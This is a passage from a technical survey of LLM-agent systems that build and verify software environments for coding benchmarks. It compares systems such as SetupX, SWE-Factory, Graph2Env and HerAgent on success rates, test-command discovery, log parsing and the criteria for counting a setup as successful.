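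A note retrieved at least five times gets a boost of 1.5 if its success rate is 20% or more, and 0.6 if the rate is below 10%. All other notes get a boost of 1. The Poetry note had helped in 37 of 63 retrievals, a success rate of 59%, so its similarity is multiplied by about 2.4. It ranks above a new note unless the new note's similarity to the problem is more than about 2.4 times as high. A language model then chooses three of the ten highest-ranked notes for the agent.

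To update the records, another model reads up to five of the agent's next steps and judges whether the advice helped. It can also answer that the effect is unclear, which counts as neither a success nor a failure for the note.

SetupX succeeded with 92 of 100 Python repositories with the notes and 82 without them, according to separate language-model agents that inspected the finished containers. Zhou and colleagues had removed all notes that came from those 100 repositories. The selection of notes matters a good deal. When SetupX used the top three search results, it succeeded with 86. After Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant notes to the collection, that number fell to 81, no better than with no notes. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

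Guo and colleagues' SWE-Factory reuses whole setups instead of individual fixes, much as SetUpAgent reuses commands that have worked. It stores the Dockerfile and test script it has verified for one issue. For the next issue from the same repository, it gives the agents the stored setup from the nearest version as a starting point. This should work well when a benchmark takes many tasks from each project. It can't help with the first task from a new repository, but notes such as SetupX's can.

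### Dividing the work among several agents

SWE-Factory also splits the job among four agents. One explores the repository and collects instructions, another writes the Dockerfile, and a third writes the script that runs the tests. The fourth builds the image, applies the reference fix, runs the script and reads the result. If something is wrong, it sends advice to whichever agent can correct it. Advice about a mistake in the test command, for example, goes only to the agent that writes the script. The process repeats for up to five rounds.

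SWE-Factory's agents write a full Dockerfile and build it in every round, while Repo2Run's agent works in a live container and produces the Dockerfile at the end. SWE-Factory therefore can't end up with a working container but a broken Dockerfile. However, it has to rebuild the image whenever the Dockerfile changes, which can be slow.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, used a similar division of work to build 45,320 Python environments from more than 12,800 repositories. They put much of their effort into making rebuilds faster. They prepared base images for Python 2.7 and every version from 3.5 to 3.14, because downloading Python during each build often caused timeouts. They told the agent to put the parts that rarely change at the top of the Dockerfile so Docker could reuse them. They also kept each image until its Dockerfile changed, which made a round about five times faster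 when only the test script needed correction. Even so, construction cost $891,000, or almost $20 per finished environment.

It's not clear how much the separate roles contribute. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested SWE-Factory's agents and RepoLaunch, which uses a single agent, on 334 issues from 40 repositories. Averaged over the language models tested, SWE-Factory's agents succeeded on 30.6% of the issues and RepoLaunch on 8.9%. But RepoLaunch also lacked stored setups and couldn't return to an earlier stage after a failed check, so the number of agents may explain little of the difference. The result also applies only to a 2025 version of RepoLaunch that the testers had extended. RepoLaunch's developers published a paper on a newer version in 2026.

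SWE-Universe's results suggest one agent can be enough if it gets good feedback. The agent has a command line and two tools that switch the repository between its broken and repaired states. With Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 75.6% of 320 pull requests, while SWE-Factory's four agents scored 35.5% on Multi-Docker-Eval with the same model. The tasks differed, and Multi-Docker-Eval's may well have been harder, but the comparison gives no reason to think four agents are necessary.

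### A graph of what the repository needs

As an attempt gets longer, the agent has to find important facts in a growing history of commands and output. This is why Repo2Run installed docx even though the manifest listed python-docx. Graph2Env stores important facts outside that history, in a graph that the agent can consult at any time.

Each node in the graph is one requirement, such as an import, a package, a system library or a service, and Graph2Env marks it as satisfied or missing when it has evidence either way. An arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* needs *v*. Where possible, Graph2Env gives a node *v* a short list of installation commands, *a*(*v*). It then arranges these lists so that every requirement comes after the things it depends on, and joins them into a build script:

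*P* = *a*(*v*₁) ‖ *a*(*v*₂) ‖ … ‖ *a*(*v*ₖ)

A program makes the first version of the graph and script from the repository's files before the agent starts. The agent then runs the script, reads the errors and corrects the graph, and Graph2Env regenerates the affected parts of the script.

The job queue RQ shows why this is useful. The agent started the Redis database in its container and everything seemed ready, but when it inspected the build script, it found no command to install Redis. It added the package redis-server to the graph and generated a new script. Pytest then listed the same 690 tests in the working container and after a clean rebuild.

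Pan and colleagues compared Graph2Env with five other agents on their 200 Python repositories. All six agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a setup counted as successful if pytest could list the tests in a rebuilt image.

| System | Type | Images that built | Successful setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | Setup agent | 180 | 81.0% |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 171 | 71.5% |
| SetupX | Setup agent | 126 | 52.5% |
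| SWE-agent | General coding agent | 111 | 50.0% |
| RAT | Setup agent | 159 | 44.0% |
| Repo2Run | Setup agent | 147 | 42.5% |

Graph2Env's lead over Claude Code was largest on the repositories that had needed the most steps in an earlier trial, where Graph2Env succeeded on 69.8% and Claude Code on 51.2%. This fits the idea that a graph is most useful in long attempts. But Graph2Env also does a clean rebuild before it accepts a setup, whereas Claude Code stopped once the check passed in the container it had been changing. Of Claude Code's Dockerfiles, 22 then failed to build, compared with one of Graph2Env's. Graph2Env set up only 19 more repositories in total, so the clean rebuild could account for much of the difference.

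Results from SWE-agent are better evidence that the graph helps. The agent's success rate rose from 50.0% to 62.0% when Pan and colleagues gave it Graph2Env's initial graph and script. Some of that gain may come from the ready-made script, but the information was clearly useful to an agent not designed for it.

The clean rebuild is slow for large machine-learning projects and projects with several services, because everything has to be installed again. These projects made up most of the 16 repositories on which Graph2Env ran out of time or steps.

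### Why Repo2Run scored 86.0% in one study and 42.5% in another

Hu and colleagues' own result for Repo2Run is about twice as high as Pan and colleagues'. The choice of repositories is a more likely reason than the measure of success, since both studies rebuilt the image from the Dockerfile and neither required the tests to pass. Hu and colleagues took Python projects created in 2024 that had at least 100 GitHub stars and at least one test, regardless of how hard they were to install. Pan and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones, and in their study Repo2Run succeeded on 66.1% of the easiest group and 18.6% of the hardest.

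The change of model may also have mattered. SWE-agent rose from 9.0% with GPT-4o in Hu and colleagues' study to 50.0% in Pan and colleagues', even though the repositories were harder. The better model seems to have helped this general agent a great deal, while Repo2Run's special actions and rules, which its developers had tested with GPT-4o, no longer gave it an advantage. Repo2Run's Dockerfiles were also less reliable in the later study, where 33 failed to build and another 16 runs reached the time limit without producing one. Finally, Li and colleagues describe the 86.0% as the best of three attempts, so it would be higher than a single-attempt result.

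A third study, by Zhou and colleagues, supports the lower figure. Repo2Run scored 45% on their 100 repositories, which came from a collection that Pan and colleagues also used. SetupX scored 92% in its developers' study but only 52.5% in Pan and colleagues'. One reason is that SetupX saves a finished container instead of writing a Dockerfile, so Pan and colleagues had to rerun its recorded commands from the beginning to compare it with the others. For 74 of the 200 repositories, they did not get an image that built. Someone who only needs the saved container might reasonably prefer the higher figure.

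### C, C++ and other languages

Most of these results are for Python, which is one of the easier languages. Two benchmarks compare several languages, and the table gives the average success rate across the models in each.

| Language | SWE-Universe, nine models | Multi-Docker-Eval, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 82% | 37% |
| JavaScript | 75% (with TypeScript) | 41% |
| Rust | 73% | 16% |
| Go | 65% | 55% |
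| Java | 64% | 11% |
| C# | 51% | not tested |
| C | 39% (with C++) | 27% |
| C++ | 39% (with C) | 11% |

In both benchmarks, the agent had to produce an environment and a test script that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. SWE-Universe's agent received the developers' changes to the tests and could take up to 100 turns. In Multi-Docker-Eval, the agents had to write a test from the issue description, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns.

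The two benchmarks also rank languages differently. Models did reasonably well on Rust and Java in SWE-Universe but very badly on them in Multi-Docker-Eval. Multi-Docker-Eval has only four or five repositories per language, so two difficult projects can greatly lower a language's score. It also uses only pull requests from after July 2025, and recent Rust projects may need a newer compiler than the one a model chooses from memory, as happened with Deno. C and C++ are near the bottom in SWE-Universe for almost every model, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder did worse on C#. In Multi-Docker-Eval, models did much better on C than on C++.

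C and C++ are difficult partly because they have no way of listing and installing dependencies that is as standard as Python's. A Python project usually names its packages in a manifest, and pip can install most of them. C and C++ projects often rely on system libraries whose package names are hard to guess, such as pcap. The agent may also need a particular compiler version and the right build options, which the repository's files don't always give.

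Compilation adds another difficulty after installation. Python runs the edited source files directly, but a C++ test runs a program compiled earlier. If the harness applies a fix and runs the tests without recompiling, it tests the old code, and the fix appears to do nothing. Badertdinov and colleagues' agent therefore adds commands that recompile the project before every test run. C and C++ projects also use many test runners, which makes the results harder to read.

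Better models solve only part of this. In Multi-Docker-Eval, about 36% of all attempts ended because the Docker image failed to build, and another 18% because the agent didn't produce a usable test script. The stronger models wrote better scripts but had almost as much trouble building the images. Even on the 67 issues whose environments could be built with a short list of standard commands, SWE-Factory's agents succeeded only 39% of the time. But those models date from 2025, and newer ones have done considerably better on other collections.

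### Newer models and repeated attempts

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested HerAgent on four existing collections of repositories, first with the older model that an earlier agent had used and then with GPT-5.4.

| Collection | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, single rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 repositories, 14 languages | ExecutionAgent, 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 64–70% |
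| 420 Python repositories | Repo2Run, 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% | 75–86% |
| 54 repositories, 7 languages | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 69–76% |
| 40 Python repositories | Installamatic, 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 75–90% |

HerAgent's main figures count a repository as a success if any of three attempts worked. The last column gives the range across the individual rounds, which is what a user who tries once should expect. On the 420 Python repositories, a single round of HerAgent with GPT-5.4 at best matched Repo2Run's published result with GPT-4o, while the three rounds combined scored eight points higher than Repo2Run.

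ExecutionAgent, by Bouzenia and Pradel, is one of the earlier agents that run one command at a time and support many programming languages. With the same model, HerAgent succeeded on only two more repositories out of 50 than ExecutionAgent, but it took 23 minutes per repository instead of 74 and cost half as much. HerAgent and Repo2Run also had nearly equal success rates, but HerAgent cost an average of $0.42 per repository, compared with $3.56 for Repo2Run.

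Switching to GPT-5.4 raised HerAgent's success rate on all four collections, by 20 points on the third. Zhou and colleagues found no gain from replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Opus 4.6 in SetupX. It succeeded with 92 of 100 repositories using either model, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than ten times as much. The two results don't really conflict, because Qwen3.5-Plus is itself a 2026 model and left SetupX few failures to correct.

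Pan and colleagues' preparation of their benchmark gives the best indication of what stronger models can do. To count the tests in each repository, they had Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 build an environment in which pytest could list as many as possible. It had up to three attempts of an hour each and a tool that rebuilt the image and reported every error. It succeeded on at least 191 of the 200 repositories, typically in seven minutes and for about a dollar. This rate may overstate its ability, because Pan and colleagues may have left out repositories for which no attempt worked. Still, a stronger model that could check its work against a clean rebuild was able to set up many of the repositories on which the six agents failed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

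## Finding the right test command and reading its results

Most of the success rates above depend on the command chosen as the check. For Python repositories, this was usually pytest, run from the repository's top folder. If the command doesn't suit the project, a sound environment fails the check, and installing more packages won't help. Even when the command is right, a program still has to interpret its text output and exit code to decide whether the environment passed.

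### One command for every project

The *fixed-command assumption*, that a single command will run the tests of every project in a given language, has many exceptions. Some projects have their own test runner, such as Django's `runtests.py`. Others keep their tests in a subproject. A *monorepo*, a repository that contains several projects, may have nothing to test in its top folder, and Badertdinov and colleagues list choosing the wrong folder as a common setup failure. Tests in compiled languages may need a build first, and some projects, such as RQ, need a running database.

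Tests can fail because of how they are started. Kronfluence, a machine-learning library, has tests for computations that run in several processes at once, and these tests read each process's number from a variable named `LOCAL_RANK`. The usual launcher for such programs sets this variable, but plain pytest doesn't, and Li and colleagues report that test collection stopped with an error. The fix is to set the variable or use the launcher rather than install another package.

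A fixed command can also report success for a project it has barely tested. In a monorepo, it might run a dozen tests from one small subproject and leave out thousands of others, and the output would still look like a complete success.

How often a standard command is enough depends on the repositories. *Discovery Agent* describes a prototype from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, that works out a project's setup, build and test commands. The prototype ran the tests in 135 of 160 repositories used to evaluate the Copilot assistant, most of which need only standard commands such as `mvn clean package`. It ran them in only 52 of another 160, whose maintainers had configured the code-analysis tool CodeQL by hand. In many cases they probably did so because CodeQL's automatic guess at the build command wasn't good enough. A language model judged the results, and for the CodeQL repositories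 it had the correct build commands to compare with but not the correct test commands, so the 52 is a rough figure.

### A syntax error with nothing missing

Li and colleagues' example of a failure caused by an unsuitable test command is a repository called cookiecutter-mlops-package. Cookiecutter is a program that creates the starting files for a new project. The user answers a few questions, such as what to call the package, and Cookiecutter copies a template folder, replacing each placeholder with an answer. This repository is one of those templates, for machine-learning projects in Python. It contains code for a project that doesn't exist yet, so an import in it looks something like this:

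`from {{cookiecutter.package}} import models`

When pytest starts in the top folder, it searches the subfolders for files named like tests and finds some inside the template. It imports one that has a brace after `from`, where Python's grammar requires a name, so Python raises a syntax error. Test collection fails, and a pipeline with a fixed command records a failed setup.

This environment has everything it needs, but the repository needs a different test command. The error is misleading because a syntax error in published code often means that the Python version is too old, so a setup agent could waste many steps trying other versions. To test the template's own repository, pytest should search only the folder containing that repository's tests, if it has any. To test what the template produces, a script should run Cookiecutter with its default answers and then run pytest inside the new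 project. Li and colleagues point out that changing pytest's exit code would not solve the problem, because the intended tests would still not have run.

### Finding the command for each repository

The alternative to a fixed command is to look for the one the developers use. *DynaCI* (2026), which presents a tool for generating CI files, lists READMEs, contributor guides, web pages and configuration files as the usual places to look. These instructions are often incomplete. In one project, `HACKING.md` gives `make test_py` as the command for the Python tests, but the command works only after the packages in `requirements.txt` are installed.

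Some sources of test commands are more trustworthy than others. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws in code written by agents, the setup agent looks for a test command first in existing Dockerfiles, then in CI files, and then in the documentation. This order makes sense, since CI files were also more useful to SetUpAgent than READMEs. An earlier version of HerAgent, which Li and colleagues described in February 2026, instructs a language model to copy every runnable command in a file and not to invent any. It later improves the commands using feedback from running them.

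In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make benchmark tasks from recorded conversations in which developers direct a coding agent, known as vibe coding. The recordings include the commands that the agent ran on the developer's computer, which most environment builders don't have. Lu and colleagues shorten each command to the program's name and at most two arguments, rank the results by frequency, and give the list to a second agent that builds the environment. The second agent uses the list as evidence of which test runner the project really uses, but must not simply replay the commands.

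A command that works for a developer may still be unsuitable for a benchmark. A developer typing `make test` wants to know whether anything broke, while a benchmark usually needs a result for every test. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore tell their agent to find the command behind `make test` and add options to it. For a Python project, the result might be:

`pytest -v --color=no -p no:cacheprovider`

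The pytest options print each test's name and result, disable coloured output, and turn off pytest's cache. The command must run the whole test suite without naming particular files. If the tests need environment variables, the agent looks for them in the documentation and CI files, and may fill in harmless dummy values.

Some commands never finish. GitHub Next found that even a unit test may stop and wait for someone to type an answer, despite instructions to the agent to avoid interactive commands. Its prototype has a language model periodically check samples of the output to judge whether the command is progressing or stuck.

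### A script for each task, or a command for one file

Once an agent has found out how to run the tests, it can put the necessary commands in a script. In SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues' agent writes a test script, `evaluation.sh`, for each task. The script may compile code, set variables or start any test runner. The harness reads only the script's exit code, so it doesn't need special support for pytest or any other runner. This helped SWE-Universe cover 52,960 repositories in many languages. If the developers' tests are hard to start, the agent may write its own tests. The scripts average 28 lines overall and 46 for C and C++. Rust scripts average only 19, probably because Rust's standard tool, Cargo, compiles and tests a project with one command.

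Guo and colleagues' SWE-Factory also relies on exit codes, but saves the code of the test command instead of the whole script's. The central lines of one script are:

```
python -m pytest tests/test_funcs.py
rc=$?
echo "OMNIGRIL_EXIT_CODE=$rc"
```

The second line stores pytest's exit code before another command can replace it, and the third prints it after a fixed marker that is easy to find in the log. The script then runs a git command. Without the marker, the script would return git's exit code, which is normally zero even when the tests have failed.

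In daVinci-Env, Fu and colleagues use a similar marker and count a missing one as a failure, so a script that crashes halfway can't pass. Because their agents may add tests that the developers never wrote, a ready-made list of fail-to-pass tests is unusable, but an exit code still works.

In 57.9% of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the developers' change touched no test files, and in every task a model writes the tests after the environment is complete. The builder must therefore supply a command that can run test files that don't exist yet, rather than a finished script. When the harness appends a file's path to the command, only that file must run. The builder may not use shortcuts such as `npm test`, which can bring in other files and options.

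Lu and colleagues check the command with the network switched off. It must return an exit code of zero for a test that should pass and a nonzero code for one that should fail. The failing test catches commands such as `pytest || true`, which return zero whatever happens. Of 156 environments the builder attempted, 138 passed all the checks on the first submission. The checks rejected 22 submissions in total, and the builder corrected all but one. These figures also include faults unrelated to the test command, such as leftover files.

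*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, combines the two approaches in one script per repository. The script's `collect` action lists the test files, and its `run` action runs one of them and prints the file's status and number of failures as JSON. The script must print valid JSON even when tests fail, so the harness treats invalid JSON as a problem with the script or environment rather than a failed test.

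### Old binaries after a new patch

In compiled languages, a patch has no effect on the tests until something rebuilds the *binaries*, the compiled programs that the tests run. Some standard test commands skip this step. For example, `ctest`, a common test runner for C and C++ projects, normally runs the existing binaries without recompiling them.

Under these conditions, an edit that breaks half of a library or doesn't compile still passes every pass-to-pass test, because the tests run against the old binaries.

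Some runners, such as `cargo test` and `go test`, avoid the problem by recompiling changed files before they run any tests. For C and C++, Badertdinov and colleagues' agent adds a rebuild, which can begin by deleting the old build. Then, if the new code doesn't compile, there is no old program to test by mistake.

A script can still hide a failed build. Badertdinov and colleagues advise their agent to shorten noisy build output with `tail`, which prints only the last lines, while preserving the exit code. But when a shell pipes a compiler's output through `tail`, it normally reports `tail`'s exit code rather than the compiler's, unless the script has turned on the `pipefail` option. Without that option, a script may treat a failed build as a success and test whatever binaries exist.

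Tests in Python projects can also run on outdated code. When pip installs a package, it normally copies it into a separate folder, and the tests may import that copy instead of the edited repository. Fu and colleagues tell their agent to install packages in development mode, which links to the repository instead of copying the package. Any parts written in C still need recompiling. Similarly, a project made from a Cookiecutter template goes out of date when an agent edits the template, so the script has to generate the project again.

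### Turning the output into results

After the tests have run, the harness has to work out which ones passed. Go's runner can print a line like this for each test:

`--- FAIL: TestParseDate (0.01s)`

A log parser for Go needs little more than one search pattern to extract each test's status and name. Other formats are harder to parse. ExUnit, Elixir's test runner, can print the same kind of line for a test whether it passes or fails, and list the failures separately in a numbered list. The example ExUnit parser from Badertdinov and colleagues therefore marks each test as passed, then changes it to failed if it also appears in the numbered list. It doesn't store module names, so two tests with the same name in different modules share a single result.

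*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in seven languages, describes several problems of this kind. In some Java projects, tests that run at the same time mix their output with no separators, so fixed rules can't parse it. Some test names include a time or a random ending. Others appear in lower case in one run and in capitals in the next, so the benchmark's developers convert all names to lower case. A harness matches tests by name, so if a test's name changes between runs, the harness treats it as one missing test and one new test.

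Badertdinov and colleagues use a language model to write log parsers. The model gets logs from a task whose tests ran without infrastructure errors, and writes a Python function that returns a status for each test name. The pipeline applies this function to the repository's other logs. If the parser fails on some of them, the model writes a new one from other successful logs, up to five times. One or two parsers are enough for most repositories, but C and C++ projects often need more because they use many different test runners.

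This procedure catches a parser that fails, but it may not catch one that returns plausible, incomplete results. Such errors can last for years even in parsers written by people. *UTBoost* (2025) found that SWE-bench's original parser had misread 55 pass-to-pass tests in one Django task. A corrected parser changed the stored test lists for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and for 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. With the new lists, 64 changes by coding agents that had passed on Lite turned out to be wrong, as did 79 on Verified. Missing tests would favour the agents, because if the parser overlooks a test when the benchmark's makers compile the lists, an agent can break that test and still pass.

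A more reliable method is to have the runner write a machine-readable report. The most common format, *JUnit XML*, began with Java's JUnit runner, and runners in many other languages can now produce it. Each test has a separate entry with its name, class and any failure, so tests that print at the same time can't garble the report. The format also distinguishes a test whose check failed from one that crashed. Badertdinov and colleagues prefer these reports where a runner supports them, particularly for Scala and related languages, where the names and order of tests in the printed output can vary between runs.

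Like binaries, test reports can go out of date. Badertdinov and colleagues' agent prints the reports into the log with a command that finds every XML file in the repository, which would include any report left over from an earlier run. Deleting old reports before each run prevents this.

When a runner has no such report, *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for producing coding tasks, has an agent write an adapter, a small program that runs the original command, parses its output and saves the results in one standard format. Because the parsing happens inside the environment, the rest of the pipeline can treat all repositories alike.

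### Exit codes and results for each test

Harnesses differ in how much of this information they keep, and each choice allows different errors.

| What the harness keeps | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One exit code | Guo and colleagues | Which tests failed, and whether they ran at all |
| Number of passes and failures | *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | One test starts passing while another breaks |
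| Status and numbers for each file | *RepoClean* | The same exchange within one file |
| Result for each named test | Badertdinov and colleagues | Tests that the parser misreads or whose names change |

Exit codes have the best measured accuracy. Guo and colleagues read 2,085 test logs from environments that their agents had built and labeled each one a pass or a failure. The exit code matched their label every time. Nine other runs had no valid exit code, usually because the script had ended unexpectedly. This is strong evidence for mainstream runners, although all the logs came from 12 repositories. The study compared exit codes only with logs, and if a script ran the wrong tests, both could indicate a pass.

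An exit code's main weakness is that it covers the whole run. If one unrelated test always fails, the code is nonzero with or without the fix, and the task is useless. Scripts that rely on exit codes therefore tend to run only a few test files related to the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues have a result for each test, so they can run the full suite and ignore the tests that fail anyway. Running the full suite makes them more likely to notice when a change breaks another part of the project.

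An exit code can also fail to distinguish tests that failed from tests that never ran. Guo and colleagues used exit codes to find tasks whose tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, then checked 1,030 candidates by hand. This method found all 718 genuine cases but also accepted 60 others, a precision of 92%. In all 60, the tests could not run before the fix. For example, the new tests in a task from attrs, a library for writing Python classes, import a function named `to_bool`, which the fix creates. Before the fix, the import fails and pytest stops during test collection. After the fix, all 21 tests pass. Guo and colleagues recommend leaving out such tasks, because an agent that chose another name for the function would fail.

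Guo and colleagues could have detected the attrs case without a log parser, because pytest returns 1 when tests fail and 2 when an error interrupts test collection. Their rule treats every nonzero code alike. Many other runners use the same code for both, though, and some return zero when there is nothing to run, as `go test` does in a folder without tests. A harness with a list of expected test names would detect that tests are missing.

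A harness that records results by test name can reject correct work over a bookkeeping detail. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), a study of eight coding agents on SWE-bench, found a task from the astronomy library Astropy in which all eight agents passed every test but the harness marked them as unsuccessful. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem. A harness that checked only the exit code would probably have accepted the agents' work.

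*SWE-Hub*'s adapters save the exit code, the number of tests, the names of failed tests and the log, so one can also compare the exit code with the parsed results. If the exit code is zero but the parser reports a failed test, or the code is nonzero but every test seems to have passed, the parser or the script is probably wrong, and somebody can look at the log before blaming the agent.

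## What counts as a successful setup

Even with the right test command and a reliable way to read its output, evaluators must decide how much of a project has to work before its setup counts as a success. The success rates in the earlier sections use different criteria. Repo2Run's 86.0% is the share of setups in which pytest could list the tests, while SetupX's 92% is the share in which language-model agents inspected the finished container and upheld no complaint about it.

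### Seven checks, from weak to strong

Suppose a Python web service keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database. The table lists seven possible checks of an environment for this service, what each would establish, and a fault each could miss.

| Check | What it establishes | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image builds | Every command in the recipe finished without an error | The recipe never installs the database driver |
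| Imports resolve on paper | The files of each imported module are present | The driver can't load because it needs a system library that is absent |
| Imports work when run | The modules load in the chosen Python version | A package that only the tests use is missing |
| Tests are collected | The runner can load the test files and list the tests | The database server is not running |
| Tests run | The runner gets to the end of the test suite | Most tests fail because they can't connect to the server |
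| Tests pass | The code behaves as those tests expect | The tests use a stand-in for the payment service, and nobody has configured the real one |
| Documented commands work | A user can do what the README describes | A feature that the README leaves out is broken |

The weakest check, whether an image builds and starts, can rank two agents in the wrong order. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) defines 2,108 requirements across 54 repositories, such as a file that must exist, a tool that the shell must find or a build command that must succeed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced images that built and started for 28 repositories with the small model GPT-4.1-mini, but for only 21 with the larger GPT-4.1. Yet the published scores imply that the small model's working images met about 43% of their requirements, weighted by importance, compared with about 67% for the larger model's.

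The order in the table is only a rule of thumb. An earlier version of HerAgent, by Li and colleagues, defines three levels, installable, testable and runnable, and treats each as requiring the one before. However, a program can run without the packages that its tests need, so a documented command may work in an environment where test collection fails.

The thoroughness of a check also matters. In Li and colleagues' scheme, one successful command is enough to reach a level. One of their examples for the testable level is printing a program's version number, so an environment could reach that level even if every real test failed.

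Machine-learning code needs further checks because it also depends on the hardware. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests environments for 44 research repositories in stages. It checks the imports, runs the model on a CPU, confirms that the machine-learning library can find the graphics processor (GPU), does a computation on one GPU, and finally runs the code on two. A library can find the GPU and still fail at the first computation because it was compiled for a different version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing. The best of four agent configurations passed the two-GPU stage for 37.5% of the repositories that support it.

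### Imports on paper and in practice

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) checks setups without running the project. It covers 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. For Python, it uses pyright, a program that analyses code without executing it, to look for each imported module among the installed packages. A Python setup passes if its installation script finishes without an error and pyright reports no missing imports anywhere in the repository. A Java or Kotlin setup passes if the project compiles.

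These checks take much less compute than running test suites, which made it practical to cover nearly a thousand repositories. Eliseeva and colleagues argue that the checks catch most setup problems except those that appear only at run time, and suggest adding test suites as agents improve.

The Python check can fail a working environment if one rarely used file imports an optional package that isn't installed, and it can pass a broken one if a module's files are present but the module can't load. Pyright also comes with descriptions of some popular packages, such as PyYAML, so if PyYAML is absent, pyright reports the problem under a different heading, which EnvBench doesn't count. The Java check can also miss problems, since `mvn compile` compiles a project's main code but not its tests.

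Zhou and colleagues ran a setup tool from EnvBench on their 100 Python repositories and found that 90% passed pyright's static import analysis, but only 38% passed when an agent tried the imports inside the container. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) repeats the comparison in the same terms.

The 38% probably doesn't measure imports alone, because it is also the tool's overall pass rate in that study, 54 points below SetupX's 92%. To pass overall, an environment also had to pass checks of its test suite and the commands in its README. Some environments that failed may therefore have had working imports, so imports could account for at most 52 points.

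The 90% is also odd because the best agent in Eliseeva and colleagues' own experiments, which used GPT-4o, passed the check for only 6.69% of the Python repositories. A newer model and a different selection of repositories may explain much of the rise, but a more lenient interpretation of pyright's output might also explain it.

Zhou and colleagues compared three specialised setup tools' own signs of success, such as a Dockerfile that built or a test runner that exited normally, with the verdicts of independent agents. Success rates based on the agents' verdicts were 23 to 52 points lower.

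### Two success rates

Pan and colleagues used two measures that fall further along the scale. All of their results cited so far use the easier one, the *environment build success rate*, which is the share of repositories for which `pytest --collect-only` exits without an error in the rebuilt image. Despite the name, building the image isn't enough to count as a success, but the tests don't have to pass or even run.

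The *environment setup success rate* gives partial credit for tests that pass. For each repository, the score is

min(*passed*, *D*) / *D*

where *passed* is the number of tests that pass and *D* is a test count that Pan and colleagues established before trying any of the systems. The final rate is the average of these scores. Each repository has equal weight, so a project with 20,000 tests counts no more than one with 20.

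Dividing the number of passing tests by the number that pytest finds in the environment can overstate success, because a bad environment can hide tests. Many Python test files contain a line that makes pytest skip the whole file if some package is missing. Pytest then lists fewer tests and still exits without an error.

Suppose a repository has 100 tests. One environment lacks a library, so pytest finds only 40 tests, and all 40 pass. Another environment has all the required libraries, and 90 of the 100 tests pass.

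| Environment | Tests found | Tests passed | Passed / found | Passed / *D*, with *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a library | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Complete | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

With *D* fixed at 100, the worse environment scores 40%, but it would get a perfect score if the denominator were each environment's own test count. The minimum in the formula keeps the score at 100% even if 110 tests pass, which can happen when an environment contains an optional package that was missing when Pan and colleagues counted the tests.

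The values of *D* come from the environments that Claude Code built with Claude Opus 5, as described earlier. Pan and colleagues accepted a count only under three conditions:

1. Test collection finished without an error twice in the built image.
2. Both runs listed exactly the same tests.
3. Every file that the repository tracks was unchanged, so the agent could not have added or removed tests.

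They kept the largest accepted count. The agent could also see which files pytest had skipped because of missing packages, and was told to install those packages where possible.

Still, *D* counts tests that pytest can list, without requiring evidence that they can all pass. Some may fail because of bugs in the project, or because they need a server that the certified environment doesn't have. A perfect environment could therefore score below 100%.

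For Python repositories that have tests but no container files, *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the measure, instead leaves out tests that still fail in a hand-checked environment because of defects in the code. This is fairer but takes more work. The criterion for success is much weaker for other languages. A Rust project only has to build, and a JavaScript or TypeScript project only needs `npm install` or `yarn install` to finish.

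The two rates differ considerably in Pan and colleagues' results. Graph2Env succeeded on 81.0% of repositories by the first measure and scored 59.3% on the second, while Claude Code's figures were 71.5% and 50.3%. Even if Graph2Env's failed environments contributed nothing to its 59.3%, those that passed collection would have passed only about 73% of their certified tests on average.

A system can also score higher on the second measure than on the first, as the simple tool pipreqs did (11.6% versus 10.0%). If one test file out of fifty can't be imported, collection fails and the repository scores zero on the first measure, but tests in the other files can still pass and count toward the second.

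### Why collection succeeds without a database

The error behind 55.6% of the failing tests in Graph2Env's successful environments, mostly a sign that a service was not running, is called `OperationalError`. Python's database libraries use it for problems such as a refused connection. A small test file shows why it comes to light so late:

```
import psycopg2, pytest

@pytest.fixture
def db():
    return psycopg2.connect(host="localhost")

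def test_order_total(db):
    ...
```

During collection, pytest imports this file. Python loads psycopg2, the PostgreSQL driver, and defines the two functions without calling either. Pytest lists `test_order_total` and exits normally. `db` is a *fixture*, a function that prepares something a test needs, and pytest calls it only when the test runs. The function then tries to connect to a server that isn't running, and the test fails.

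The driver and the server are separate programs, and test collection needs only the driver. Pan and colleagues told the agent that counted the tests to install drivers but not to start any servers. An agent that aims to collect tests successfully has little reason to start a server.

The 55.6% is a share of failing tests, not of repositories. One project with thousands of database tests could contribute a large part of it, so it doesn't follow that half of all environments lack a service.

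Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that started the server but still stopped too soon. The Python client for the database TerminusDB has integration tests that send requests to a running server. Both SetupX and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, started the server and installed the client. SetupX then ran one file of integration tests, of which 122 passed and five were skipped. Qwen Code stopped after pytest listed 1,499 tests. Its environment may have been nearly as good, but Qwen Code had much less evidence of that. It also left the Python installation off the shell's search path, so typing `pytest` would have caused an error.

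### Checking a clean rebuild

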